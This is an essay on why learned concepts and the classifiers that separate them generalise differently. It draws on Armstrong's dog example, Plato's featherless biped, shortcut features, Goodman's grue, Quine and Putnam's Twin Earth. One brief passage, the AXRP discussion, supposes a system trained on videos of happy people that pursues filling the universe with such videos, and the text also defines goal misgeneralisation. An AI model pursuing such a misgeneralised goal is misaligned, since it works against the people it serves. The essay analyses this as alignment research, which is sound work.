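# Why learned concepts and the classifiers that separate them generalise differently in new environments

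## A concept learned from examples and the rule that sorts them

People learn most of their categories from examples, and so do the machine-learning systems that sort photographs or read X-rays. The examples settle how a learner should treat the things it has already met, but they are a much weaker guide to kinds of things that were not around at the time. Philosophers have approached this problem through the theory of definition, and computer scientists by studying how trained systems behave on unfamiliar data. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before moving to the company Aligned AI, combined the two approaches in 2023 with a story about dogs.

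Suppose someone grows up in a place where every dog is small and black, and no other animal or object of that size is black. They could pick out the dogs there without error just by checking whether each thing is small and black. Their answers would be the same as those of a neighbour who had learned what a dog is. The two would start to disagree in the wider world, where there are white poodles and small black rocks. Most people with that upbringing would take a white poodle for a dog of an unfamiliar colour and would not mistake the rocks for dogs. Someone who relied only on size and colour would classify the rocks as dogs and leave out the poodles.

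The story is invented, and psychologists have to measure how people actually extend a category they have learned. The story distinguishes the person's concept, "dog", from the person's test, which happens to pick out the dogs in one environment, meaning the set of objects or situations that a learner meets. This difference normally doesn't show when the person sorts every example correctly.

### Three kinds of definition, and something that is not one

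Philosophers recognise many kinds of definition, and three matter here. An intensional definition states a condition in terms of other concepts, for example "a bachelor is an unmarried man". A listener who already understands "unmarried" and "man" can immediately apply it to any man.

An extensional definition lists everything a concept picks out, a set that logicians call the concept's extension. A list of the countries in the European Union is one example. Such a list is exact, but it doesn't help identify new members, so someone had to add Croatia when it joined in 2013.

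An ostensive definition explains a word by pointing at examples. Some writers call this an extensional definition. An adult says "that's a dog, and so is that one over there", and leaves the child to generalise. Many children get a decent grasp of "dog" this way, from live dogs and dogs on screens, and most carry it into adulthood without replacing it with anything more precise. The adult supplies the examples, but the definition also depends on what the child makes of them, which the adult can't see directly.

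Armstrong acknowledges that purely ostensive definitions are rare. A child who meets a dog for the first time already knows from other animals that living things move about and remain the same individuals from one day to the next, and can apply this knowledge to dogs. The child can also learn from someone else, rather than from experience, that larger dogs are more aggressive. So the person in the story extends "dog" using years of experience with animals and stones as well as a handful of small black examples, and that experience is surely a large part of why the person isn't tempted to count the rocks as dogs.

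A separating rule is any rule that tells the members of a category from the non-members within one environment. Armstrong calls it a "distinction". Unlike these definitions, a separating rule does not have to express what dogs are; it only has to give "yes" for every dog in the environment and "no" for everything else there. More than one rule can do this. If the dogs at home are the only things there that bark, and also the only things that are small and black, then "it barks" and "it is small and black" sort that environment equally well, and nothing at home can show which of the two somebody is using.

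Even adults with scientific training easily confuse the rule with a definition. Armstrong's example is the claim that to be male is to have a Y chromosome. In humans, the chromosome goes with maleness closely enough to serve as a test. But if the claim were a definition, nobody before the twentieth century would have had any idea what maleness was. The definition also fails for chickens, because the males have no Y chromosome.

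### Plato's man

The best-known failure of a separating rule is some twenty-three centuries old. In Plato's dialogue the *Statesman*, a speaker called the Eleatic Stranger wants to say what sort of herd a statesman looks after. His young companion proposes dividing animals into humans and beasts. The Stranger objects that "beasts" is only a name for whatever remains once humans are removed, and that a crane able to give names could equally separate cranes from all other animals, humans included. Later he offers his own shortcut. He starts with the animals that walk and keeps those with two feet. That group contains only humans and birds, so he divides it by feathers, which leaves humans as the featherless bipeds.

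That last step depends on the phrase "with nothing else", which is about which animals exist, not what a human is. Ben-Asher (2024), in *Herds of Featherless Bipeds*, says the exercise aims to define the human herd by separating it from other herds, and reports that most modern readers find the result disappointing. She does not, because she sees the lack of feathers as part of human nature. She argues that feathers and horns protect the animals that have them, and that a creature without such protection is exposed in a way that makes politics necessary.

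Her argument rests on the difference between lacking something and merely being different from it. Every human is a non-frog, but human nature would have been the same if frogs had never existed. The rule "small and black" likewise picks out dogs only because of what else is around, and adding one small black rock would make it fail without changing any dog. Whether "featherless" does better is a question for Plato scholars. Even if Ben-Asher is right, being featherless is only one part of what a human is, and the formula still fits anything else with two legs and no feathers.

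According to Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (R. D. Hicks's translation, 1925), a collection of philosophers' lives written some six centuries after the event, Plato won applause for defining man as a featherless two-footed animal. Diogenes the Cynic then plucked a fowl, so that it fit the definition without being a man, carried it into the lecture room and announced, "Here is Plato's man." The clause "having broad nails" was then added to the definition.

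Armstrong is interested in how quickly the definition was repaired. Nobody in the anecdote stops to consider whether a plucked fowl might be human. They can see that it is not, so they change the definition to exclude it. (Diogenes Laertius does not record who made the change; Armstrong attributes it to Plato.) They could not have learned that the fowl wasn't human from the original definition, because the fowl satisfied it. They knew from a concept of "human" that they had all formed over a lifetime of meeting humans. "Featherless biped" was a separating rule for ordinary Athenian conditions, where birds have feathers, and they dropped it as soon as it conflicted with the concept.

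The fowl can be called a conflicting case, an item on which two rules that used to agree give different answers. The story may well be made up, but the point doesn't depend on it being true. The repair is only a better rule. It excludes poultry, but it would fail on a two-legged creature with flat nails that is not a human being.

### The same trouble in a trained system

Plato's audience had a concept to fall back on. With a machine it is far less clear that there is anything behind the rule.

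A classifier is a trained system that applies a separating rule. For example, it might take an image and output "dog" or "not dog". The trainers gather examples, called the training data, attach the right label to each, and run a procedure that adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the rule by hand. A feature is any property of the input that the output can depend on, such as the outline of an ear, the colour of the ground or a smudge in the corner of the picture. The trainers in effect give an ostensive definition, by showing examples, and then score the system only on whether it sorts correctly.

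*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes a classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The trainers want it to sort the pictures by the look of the animal, which is the intended feature. The background is a shortcut feature, a property that goes with the label in training but is not what the trainers meant. A system that only tells white from green gets every training picture right. Because every wolf is on snow and every fox is on grass, the two features are perfectly correlated, and the labels contain no information about which one to use. The two features would give different labels for a wolf standing on grass.

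Armstrong gave another example of complete correlation in a 2022 episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment, titled *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In the training data, every picture of a smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every picture of an unsmiling face has the word "sad". The system is then shown an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, remarked that it isn't obvious whether people would want the system to go by the face or the word. He is right, since somebody might be building a system to read captions. "Intended" and "shortcut" describe what the trainers have in mind, which can't be determined from the training pictures.

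Even the idea that there are two features to choose between comes from the human observer. In the same interview, Armstrong described images that show either two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, with one digit above the other. People see an upper digit and a lower digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would be enough to sort the images, and so would any of hundreds of other fragments. "Upper digit" and "lower digit" become the useful units when images with a zero above a one are added, because the two digits then differ while the curves within each digit still occur together.

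The wolves' move to the meadow is an example of what engineers call distribution shift, a change between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later used on. The later data are then called out-of-distribution. Franklin and colleagues hold that such shifts occur everywhere and make all machine-learning models get worse in use, which is a sweeping claim for a primer that reports no measurements of its own. Some shifts do no such damage. If next year's pictures contain twice as many foxes, all of them still on grass, a rule based on colour will still score perfectly. The rule starts to fail when the colour suggests one animal and the picture shows the other, as with wolves on grass.

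Conflicting cases also occur in practice. Franklin and colleagues cite a system that appeared to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays but was actually detecting chest drains. Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the system could find only patients who had already been diagnosed. The conflicting case is a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, which is the kind of patient an automatic detector should find.

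### From model splintering to definitions

Armstrong's 2020 work on what he called model splintering started from a change in the learner's picture of the world rather than from definitions. Rohin Shah's newsletter issue *AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework* (2020) summarises the idea. When a learner moves from a coarse model to a finer one, what used to be a single situation becomes several. Someone who treats all gases as ideal sees "a litre of gas" at a given temperature and pressure as one situation, but the more accurate van der Waals equations apply differently to different gases, so someone using them has to ask whether the litre is nitrogen or oxygen. Goals can splinter too. If people once wanted to reward "honour", and honour has since broken up into several narrower ideas, it is unclear which of them should be rewarded. Shah thought the approach might be fruitful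 for people who wanted to treat out-of-distribution problems more formally.

However, the fit with those problems was loose. A white cat is out of distribution for a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs, so the classifier will probably make a mistake. Its inputs have changed, but its model has not become any finer. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong placed all such cases on one continuum, with a revolution in physics at one end and a repainted car at the other.

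By 2022, Armstrong, writing with Rebecca Gorman, still called the breakdown "model splintering" and had named the remedy "concept extrapolation", which means carrying a feature or concept over from one model of the world to another. They call it "value extrapolation" when the concept is a value or a goal. They argued that breakdowns should be expected because most descriptive labels stand for bundles of correlated features, and a label stops applying cleanly when those correlations break down. Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

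Franklin and colleagues illustrate this with the concept of death. For most of history, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain occurred together, and people could define death by the heart because it was the easiest to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. An automated police officer that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Doctors and lawyers now define death by the brain, and may have to change the definition again if anyone learns to repair brains. According to the primer, only concepts that can be stated fully in mathematics avoid this problem.

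In March 2023 Armstrong introduced the example of dogs and changed his emphasis. He now kept the list of examples fixed while the set of objects grew, and compared what happened to the concept with what happened to the rule. He suggested that neural networks, which underlie most modern classifiers, typically fail out of distribution because they extend the rule they have learned, when their makers wanted them to extend the concept. He offered no experiment to support this diagnosis. His thesis is that a learner which has only ever had to tell a category from everything else in one environment may have acquired a rule that does just that, and that the rule and the concept can stop matching once new kinds of object appear.

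## Why the rule and the concept need not agree in a wider environment

*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong's 2023 post with the story of the dogs, also states his thesis in a few symbols. They show the exact step at which a learner can lose the concept while keeping a perfect score.

### Two routes to a rule for new objects

Let E be the environment, and let S be the examples of dogs that somebody has pointed out to the learner. The learner generalises from S to a category S_E, which contains the examples and everything else in E that naturally belongs with them. For a child who has been shown a handful of dogs, S_E is all the dogs in E. The separating rule d gives 1 for every object in S_E and 0 for everything else in E.

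Now suppose the environment grows to E′, which contains all of E and some new objects. Someone who wants a rule for the dogs in E′ can get one in two ways. They can extend the concept by going back to the examples S and working out which objects in E′ belong with them. This gives a new category, S_E′, and a rule that outputs 1 for objects inside it and 0 for objects outside it. Or they can extend the rule d, which already sorts the objects in E, by applying it to the new objects in whatever way seems most natural. This gives a second rule, d′.

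Armstrong claims that d′ can be very different from the rule for S_E′. In mathematical terms, the two routes form a square that does not commute.

The rule and the concept need not agree in E′, because two concepts, such as "dog" and "small black thing", can pick out the same things in E but different things in E′. Both concepts produce the same d, since d records only which members of E are included. Anyone who has only d must therefore arrive at the same d′ for both, and that d′ will be wrong for at least one of them. Someone who extends the concept instead can look at the examples again. The dogs have fur, breathe and have puppies, which may help in classifying a white poodle. These features may not be enough, however, and Armstrong admits that he is presuming a single natural S_E′ where there could be several candidates.

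### One function, many algorithms

That argument considers only the answers d gives. In an important aside, Armstrong notes that a given category and environment have only one rule if a rule is a function, but many if it is an algorithm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) contrasts two ways of defining a function. In set theory, a function is a set of input-output pairs, so two functions with the same pairs are the same function. The lambda calculus, a notation for computation, treats a function as a procedure for getting the output from the input. The article compares "the highest mountain on Earth" with "the highest mountain in the Himalayas". Both descriptions refer to Everest, but if Mount Rushmore were 9,100 metres taller, the first would refer to Rushmore and the second would still refer to Everest.

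As a set of pairs, d has one entry for each object in E and none for a white poodle, so it does not determine how to classify one. Classifying the poodle requires an algorithm, such as "check whether it is small and black". Extending the rule therefore means running one of the algorithms that compute it, and the result depends on which one. A trained classifier is always an algorithm, so it produces an output for any picture of the right format, including pictures of things its trainers never thought about.

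Some differences between algorithms are harmless because they never change the answer. The encyclopedia's example is adding one to a number versus adding two and then subtracting one. Two classifiers could likewise differ internally and never disagree in any environment. Their internal differences cause problems only when they give different answers for something in E′.

### Thirty objects, then sixty-five

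Suppose E contains 10 small black dogs, 10 green bushes and 10 grey houses. E′ adds 20 white poodles and 15 small black rocks, which makes 65 objects, 30 of them dogs. Each of the four algorithms below sorts E without error.

| Algorithm for "dog" | Errors in E | The 20 white poodles | The 15 small black rocks | Errors in E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it small and black? | 0 | all wrong | all wrong | 35 |
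| Is it one of the ten dogs already seen? | 0 | all wrong | all right | 20 |
| Is it neither green nor grey? | 0 | all right | all wrong | 15 |
| Is it an animal? | 0 | all right | all right | 0 |

"Small and black" gets every new object wrong, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 46%. The second algorithm does better, although it has only memorised ten dogs and outputs "no" for everything else. It scores lower than "neither green nor grey" only because E′ happens to contain more poodles than rocks.

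The rule "Is it an animal?" makes no errors in E′, but it isn't the concept of a dog either. If five cats were added, it would make five errors. None of the 65 objects could have shown this, so a perfect score in E′ doesn't prove that a rule will work in the next environment, just as a perfect score in E didn't prove that a rule would work in E′.

The table covers every possibility for a learner that treats all the poodles alike and all the rocks alike. A learner that can tell individual poodles and individual rocks apart can answer "yes" or "no" separately for each of the 35 new objects, which gives 2³⁵ possible labellings, or about 34 billion. All of them are compatible with a perfect score on E, but only one labels every new object correctly.

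*7.6 Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the general form of the same count. If a learner describes things by m yes-or-no features, there are 2^m possible descriptions, and a classifier has to give an answer for each. Training examples with n different descriptions fix only n of those answers. With ten features and thirty examples that all have different descriptions, 994 of the 1,024 answers are still open.

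The textbook connects this to the no-free-lunch theorem from computer science. Across all the ways the world could be that fit the training data, any two classifiers outperform each other on the unseen items equally often. In the dog example, "small and black" and "is an animal" give opposite answers for all 35 new objects, so whatever the correct labels are, one classifier is right wherever the other is wrong. "Small and black" therefore does better in exactly half of the 34 billion possible labellings.

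According to the textbook, learning still works because some functions are much more likely than others, and a learner needs a preference among them in addition to its data. For example, nobody uses the word "dog" for seven particular poodles and nine of the rocks. The preference that rules out such a labelling must come from something other than the thirty labels in E, because all 34 billion functions fit those labels equally well.

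### When the two routes meet

The two routes give the same result whenever the algorithm and the concept agree about every new object. For example, they agree trivially if E′ adds only red buses.

The case where E already contains the conflicting examples is more useful. If one white poodle and one small black rock were among the original thirty, with the right labels, "small and black" would misclassify both and would no longer be a separating rule for E. Of the four algorithms in the table, only "is it an animal?" would still sort everything correctly.

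Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, divide research on shortcuts by whether any labelled examples break the correlation. If some do, the correlation is incomplete. They report that existing work largely deals with incomplete correlations, by giving extra weight to the examples that break them. When the correlation is complete, as with the wolves on snow, there are no such examples to weight, and the paper calls the correct generalisation "fundamentally underspecified".

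Their formal definition of concept extrapolation is close to Armstrong's symbols. The learner gets labelled items from one distribution and unlabelled items from another, and has to reproduce a human concept on the unlabelled ones. Without labels, it can't measure its accuracy there. The unlabelled items still help a little. A learner given the poodles and rocks can detect that being black and being an animal do not always go together, which it could not have detected in E, but the items don't show which of the two goes with "dog".

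A few conflicting cases are not a complete cure, though. A single labelled poodle settles the matter only for a learner that treats other poodles the same way. For the learner with 34 billion labellings to choose from, it merely halves the number. The learner also has to care about rare mistakes. If the trainers add one poodle to the thirty objects, "small and black" is still right about 30 of the 31, or 97%, and a training procedure that tolerates a few errors may well keep it. (Which rule training actually favours is an empirical matter.)

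### What the bushes and houses contribute

A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an ostensive definition also gives information about what it leaves out. An adult who points at a dog in the street conveys that this creature is special and that the things around it are not dogs. Trainers do this more explicitly when they give a classifier labelled examples of non-members.

In the example, the twenty non-members limit how wide a learner can make its category. The ten dogs alone would fit the rule "everything is a dog". The bushes rule out both that and "every living thing is a dog", and the houses rule out "everything that isn't green is a dog".

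In the 1960s E. Mark Gold studied a learner that must identify an unknown language, meaning a set of strings, by seeing its members one at a time. He proved that for most classes of languages the learner cannot do this from members alone. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that the difficulty comes from languages that contain one another. If there are only two candidates, the learner can guess the smaller one and switch when it sees a string outside it. But suppose the candidates include every finite set of strings and one infinite set. A learner that always guesses the smallest set that fits will never arrive at the infinite set, while one that guesses the infinite set too early cannot discover its mistake, because every string it sees afterwards fits its guess.

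*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a later result by Angluin, who showed that languages which are unidentifiable in Gold's sense remain so even when the examples are drawn at random from the language. These theorems don't strictly apply to dogs, because there are only finitely many of them, but a similar problem arises. A child who thinks "dog" covers all animals will not discover the mistake by seeing more dogs, but can discover it from one adult saying "no, that's a cat".

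And yet people often manage without being told "no". Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain how someone can generalise sensibly from one or a few positive examples, by combining what they already know about plausible word meanings with the statistical structure of the examples. Part of the idea is that a narrow concept makes its own examples more probable than a wide one does. Suppose someone draws three dogs at random from E′, putting each back before the next draw, and all three are small and black. Under the hypothesis "black dog" this was certain to happen. Under the hypothesis "dog", which covers the 20 poodles too, it had a chance of one in 27. The draws therefore favour "black dog" by 27 to 1, although nobody has said anything about poodles. (This does not contradict Angluin, whose learner does not know how likely each example is to turn up.)

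However, the calculation works only for a learner who knows about white dogs. In E every dog is black, so "dog" and "black dog" cover the same ten animals, and the draws are equally likely under both. A learner can infer something from the lack of poodles among the examples only if they think a poodle could have been drawn.

The experimental evidence also has limits. Xu and Tenenbaum reported that people who saw three Dalmatians with a made-up name extended the name narrowly. Spencer, Perone and colleagues later found that people did this only when they saw the examples all at once, even with six examples instead of three. They attribute the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison. If they are right, people may not be reasoning about missing examples.

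Non-members help to limit a category, but they also determine how little a learner needs to notice to recognise its members. Bushes and houses are so unlike dogs that almost any difference is enough to separate them. If E had contained black cats and black stones instead, "small and black" would have failed immediately, and a learner would have had to look at muzzles or listen for barking. The ten dogs would have been the same, just as humans would be the same if there were no frogs in Ben-Asher's example.

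### Is the concept only a better classifier?

A sceptic could object that the comparison is unfair because a concept is itself a separating rule. Someone who recognises a white poodle as a dog has also learned from examples something that takes in an object and gives a yes or a no, and it sorts E perfectly. It therefore meets the definition of a separating rule, and calling it a concept only records that it did well in E′. Armstrong's notation invites this objection because he defines S_E′ as the natural extension of the examples, which makes the concept's answer right by stipulation. On this view, the comparison is between a good classifier and a bad one, and the obvious remedy is better training.

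Every procedure that sorts E correctly is an algorithm for d, however sophisticated, including whatever goes on in the brain of an expert dog breeder.

The best reply is that people extend S using what they already know about other things. Armstrong describes how an algorithm might do the same with pictures. For example, an algorithm might have to estimate how closely related two images of dogs are. The dogs are in different poses and seen from different angles, and the algorithm has no other pictures of dogs. It cannot infer from these two images alone that dogs can change their pose.

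Suppose it then receives many pictures of other animals in various poses, or videos of them moving. From these it can learn that animals change pose, and how their appearance typically changes with the angle. Because the dogs look a lot like the other animals, it can infer that dogs probably move in the same way. It should then conclude that the two pictures are similar, with colour and texture as the only major differences. Armstrong adds that a person could shorten the process by telling it that dogs are animated entities.

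The same is true of the white poodle. Someone who has seen brown and grey horses has a reason to expect colour to vary within a kind of animal. The thirty labels contain none of this knowledge, and a learner whose only task is to sort E doesn't need it.

Armstrong made a bolder version of this claim in the AXRP interview. Suppose trainers show a system videos of happy people, with videos of sad people as negative examples. The trainers care about the people, but the explanation that best fits the data is about the videos, and a system that followed it would try to fill the universe with videos of happy people. Armstrong thinks a system with a good model of the world could easily find the other explanation, that there are real humans who are sometimes happy. This would be a far more obvious candidate than share prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He called this a strong belief that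 he had not proved. Even if he is right, background knowledge would only make the intended concept a candidate, since by his own account the unwanted one fits the data better.

The sceptic replies that a classifier can have background knowledge too. Engineers can train a network on many other images before they show it any dogs. If it then classifies poodles correctly, the concept again looks like a classifier with more background knowledge. This seems right, and it counts against any version of the thesis in which concepts and rules are different kinds of thing, only one of which extends properly. Concepts go wrong as well. Armstrong thinks it plausible that someone who had seen only small black dogs would mistake a wolf for a dog.

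The proposed remedy, better training, would have to give the learner a different sort of information, because the rule "small and black" already made no mistakes in E. Ten thousand more black dogs, green bushes and grey houses would not have improved the rule, and no score on E could have revealed that the learner was missing information.

The rule and the concept also lead to different behaviour, which we can describe without deciding what a concept is. Suppose the ten black things are labelled with a foreign word, and the learner finds out that they are porcelain ornaments, while all thirty labels stay the same. A person would now expect the word to cover white porcelain figures but not live poodles. Someone who only checked for "small and black" would give the same answers as before. A learner could be anywhere between these extremes, so the difference is a matter of degree, but it is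 a difference in what the learner's answers depend on and not just in how many are right.

### The Y chromosome as a second test

Armstrong's example of the Y chromosome is harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because the rule is much better than "small and black". The dogs' colour was a coincidence, whereas the Y chromosome normally carries the gene that starts the development of testes. In humans it is therefore close to the cause of being male, and testing for it gives the wrong answer only in rare cases. If a rule like this fails elsewhere, it is hard to attribute the failure to a poor classifier.

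Let E be all humans, and let E′ be all humans and birds. Birds have a different pair of sex chromosomes, Z and W. Males have two Zs, and females have one of each. The rule therefore classifies every bird as "not male".

Armstrong instead says that the definition would make all male birds female and all female birds male. This result comes from a different algorithm, "has two different sex chromosomes", which sorts humans equally well because men typically have an X and a Y and women two Xs. Female birds have two different sex chromosomes, so the algorithm labels them male. Both algorithms are biologically sound and compute the same function on humans, but they fail on birds in different ways.

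The ordinary concept of maleness seems to do much better, since it lets people tell cocks from hens, but this is weak evidence that concepts generalise better than rules. Farmers learned what "male" means from bulls, rams and cocks as well as from men, so birds were in their E from the beginning and they never had to extend the concept to them. Armstrong's point about the definition still stands.

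A fairer comparison would use an animal that people had not met when they learned the word. Male seahorses carry the young in a pouch and give birth to them. Someone relying on the everyday idea of a father would probably mistake the male for the female. Armstrong quotes another blogger's list of what is typical of men, which includes blue jeans and a baritone voice, and describes it as a reminder of properties, not a definition. Most of that list would not help someone identify a male seahorse.

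Biologists correctly tell male seahorses from female ones because they go by the size of the sex cells, which are small in males and large in females. They arrived at this criterion by comparing many species, so they relied on background knowledge, as the reply to the sceptic would predict. But they apply it to the seahorse as an explicit rule.

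## What makes one extension of a concept the right one

Biologists call the seahorse with the pouch male because it produces the smaller sex cells. If they had gone by which parent gives birth, they would have called it female. The examples from which people first learned the word "male" fit both rules, because bulls, rams and men all have small sex cells and none of them gives birth. Armstrong's thesis requires one of these extensions to be the natural one, since otherwise a separating rule would have no natural extension to depart from. Several philosophers have doubted that examples have a natural extension.

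### Pointing at two nuts

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the classic discussion of ostensive definition. In section 28, someone defines the number two by pointing at two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". Wittgenstein calls this definition perfectly exact, but asks how it could work. A listener who doesn't know what sort of thing the speaker is naming may suppose that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. The listener could also take a person's name, defined by pointing, for the name of a colour, or even of a point of the compass.

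The speaker can try saying "This number is called 'two'", but that works only for a listener who already understands "number". Otherwise the speaker has to explain "number" in other words, which the listener could also misunderstand. In section 30, Wittgenstein says that an ostensive definition explains a word when its role in the language is already clear. Someone who knows that "sepia" names a colour can learn which colour from a single sample. Likewise, showing someone a chess piece and saying "this is the king" teaches them how to use it only if they already know the rules, or at least know from other games what a piece is.

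Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, concludes that naming presupposes too much ability with language to be its foundation. In Wittgenstein's later view, the foundation is something like custom, or training in shared activities. This agrees with Armstrong's remark that people fit "dog" into a framework of other concepts. A child who has learned "cat" and "horse" is ready to learn "dog" as another kind of animal. A classifier that gets only the labels 1 and 0 has no such framework, and nothing in the labels indicates that they stand for a kind of animal rather than a colour.

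How people took a definition shows in how they use the word afterwards. Wittgenstein also considers whether a listener could understand the definition just by noticing what the speaker has in mind. A speaker who means the shape of an object may follow its outline with their eyes, and a listener may see this, feel what the speaker feels, and still use the word for something else.

The philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened this problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose somebody has only added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When they are asked for 68 + 57, everybody expects them to answer 125. Kripke asks which fact about their past makes 125 the answer that fits what they meant by "plus", and makes 5 a mistake. His puzzle is about what makes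 an answer correct rather than how to predict people's answers.

### Emeralds and the calendar

Nelson Goodman had found a similar problem in predictions about the world. He defined a predicate, "grue", that applies to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Let t be the start of 2030. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and so it is also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about the first emerald that somebody digs up and examines in 2030. The first predicts a green stone and the second a blue one. (No emerald has to change colour for this. Whether a stone is grue depends on its colour and on when someone examines it.)

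"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that the definition of "green" would also mention one if we started with "grue" and a partner word, "bleen". "Bleen" applies to things examined before 2030 if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is either grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before then, and their words would look as simple to them as "green" and "blue" do to us.

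One objection to this reply is that complexity doesn't depend on how many words a language needs. A machine that detects grue has to check the date as well as the stone, which a machine that detects green doesn't. That seems a fair answer for emeralds, but it is less helpful for dogs. A machine that works from the brightness of pixels can easily check whether something is small and black, but needs a great deal of computation to check whether it is an animal. If the right rule is the one that is simplest to state in terms of pixels, it will be the rule that fails on poodles.

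Goodman's own solution was that "green" is the right predicate to project because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". This solution relies on speakers' habits, which they formed in the environment they already knew. In a village where all the dogs are small and black, "small and black" could be as well entrenched as any other predicate.

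Extending a familiar predicate to new cases can also give false predictions, even when it has fitted every past case. Chemists long regarded xenon as inert, until Neil Bartlett made it react with platinum hexafluoride on the evening of 23 March 1962. Call a sample "inertactive" if it fails to react in a test before that date, or reacts in a test on or after it. All the earlier failures to make xenon react fitted "inertactive" as well as they fitted "inert". This doesn't justify using predicates like "inertactive", because nobody could have known in advance which date to put in the definition.

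### Quine and the sense of similarity

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected Goodman's puzzle with an older one. A black raven gives some support to "all ravens are black". That sentence is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which has a green leaf as an instance. The leaf should therefore support the claim about ravens, which seems absurd. Quine answered that "raven" and "black" are suitable for making predictions from examples, but "non-raven" and "non-black" need not be. Non-ravens include leaves, teapots and everything else, which have little in common. Plato's Stranger objected to the word "beasts" for much the same reason. A separating rule doesn't capture this distinction, because a rule that gives 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else separates them equally well with the two numbers swapped.

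Quine thought that people have an innate flair for recognising natural kinds, such as ravens, and that this flair depends on a sense of similarity. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example from behavioural psychology. If an experimenter rewards a response to a red circle, a pink ellipse will bring out the response more readily than a blue triangle. Without some prior sense of which qualities are closer to each other, nobody could acquire a habit, because all stimuli would seem equally alike.

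In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he explains that this sense of similarity works because natural selection presumably produced it, to the extent that it fits regularities in nature and makes simple predictions succeed. This sense changes as a person grows up, and science eventually supplies standards of similarity that come from theories and have little to do with how things look. The biologists' treatment of seahorses is an example of this last stage.

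Quine's account explains fairly well why people prefer "green" to "grue". It gives less reason to trust our sense of similarity in new environments, because natural selection could favour that sense only for how well it worked where our ancestors lived. Some philosophers also find the account circular, because it relies on evolutionary biology, which scientists established by induction.

Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine wrote that relative similarity is objective and natural kinds are not, and that biological species are "atypically clean-cut". If so, Armstrong's dogs are an unusually easy example, because there is a fairly definite fact about whether a strange animal is a dog but no comparable fact about whether a strange way of life is happy.

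Even with animals, the answer can depend on the purpose. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, defends Goodman's more modest claim that some kinds are relevant for particular purposes, and that nothing more general can be said. He asks whether biological classifications are natural because they represent form and function or because they capture evolutionary history. The thylacine, an extinct Australian hunter, looked much like a dog but was a marsupial, more closely related to the kangaroo. Someone studying how predators chase their prey has a reason to group it with dogs that someone studying descent lacks.

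Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, is more optimistic. Many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together, with no single property that every member must have. Boyd holds that there are very good reasons to treat many such clusters, including social ones, on the model of natural kinds, provided that they matter for explanation or induction. On this view, investigators can discover that they drew a kind's boundary in the wrong place. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, began his *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) by remarking that successful AI requires solving some philosophical problems and evading others, and that natural kinds seemed to be a problem to evade.

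### Water on Twin Earth

Quine held that the standard of similarity depends largely on the learner, while Kripke and Hilary Putnam thought the things the learner was pointing at play a larger role in determining a concept's extension.

In lectures from 1970, Kripke distinguished between using a description to give a word's meaning and using it only to fix what the word refers to. Astronomers introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and from then on the name belonged to that planet. If a collision had knocked Neptune out of the solar system long before, it would still have been Neptune, although it would never have disturbed Uranus. Kripke argued similarly that people may pick out tigers by their looks, but an animal with exactly those looks and the insides of a reptile would not be a tiger, and a tiger that has lost a leg still is one. So a description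 can identify the animals a word was first applied to without settling what else the word covers.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, made the point with an imaginary planet. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water", and nobody can tell the two liquids apart by ordinary means. The key passage, reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, is set in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth may be exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and thoughts, with the same beliefs about what each calls "water". Yet Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, as they would two centuries later.

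Let E be Earth in 1750, and suppose the separating rule "a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes" sorts E without error. Now let E′ contain both planets. The rule accepts both liquids, but the extension of Oscar₁'s word contains only the liquid on Earth, and the extension of Oscar₂'s word contains only the liquid on the other planet. Both men use the same rule, and for each of them it wrongly accepts the other planet's liquid. The rule alone doesn't determine which liquid to exclude, because that depends on each man's samples.

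In the story of the dogs, the concept and a person's verdict usually agree, because a person who meets a white poodle usually recognises it as a dog. But if Oscar₁ had travelled to Twin Earth in 1750, he would have called a lake there water, and in Putnam's view he would have been mistaken. Putnam estimates that scientists on the two planets would have needed about fifty years to discover that they understood the word differently. If Putnam is right, a learner and its teachers may both be unable to recognise the right extension when they need it.

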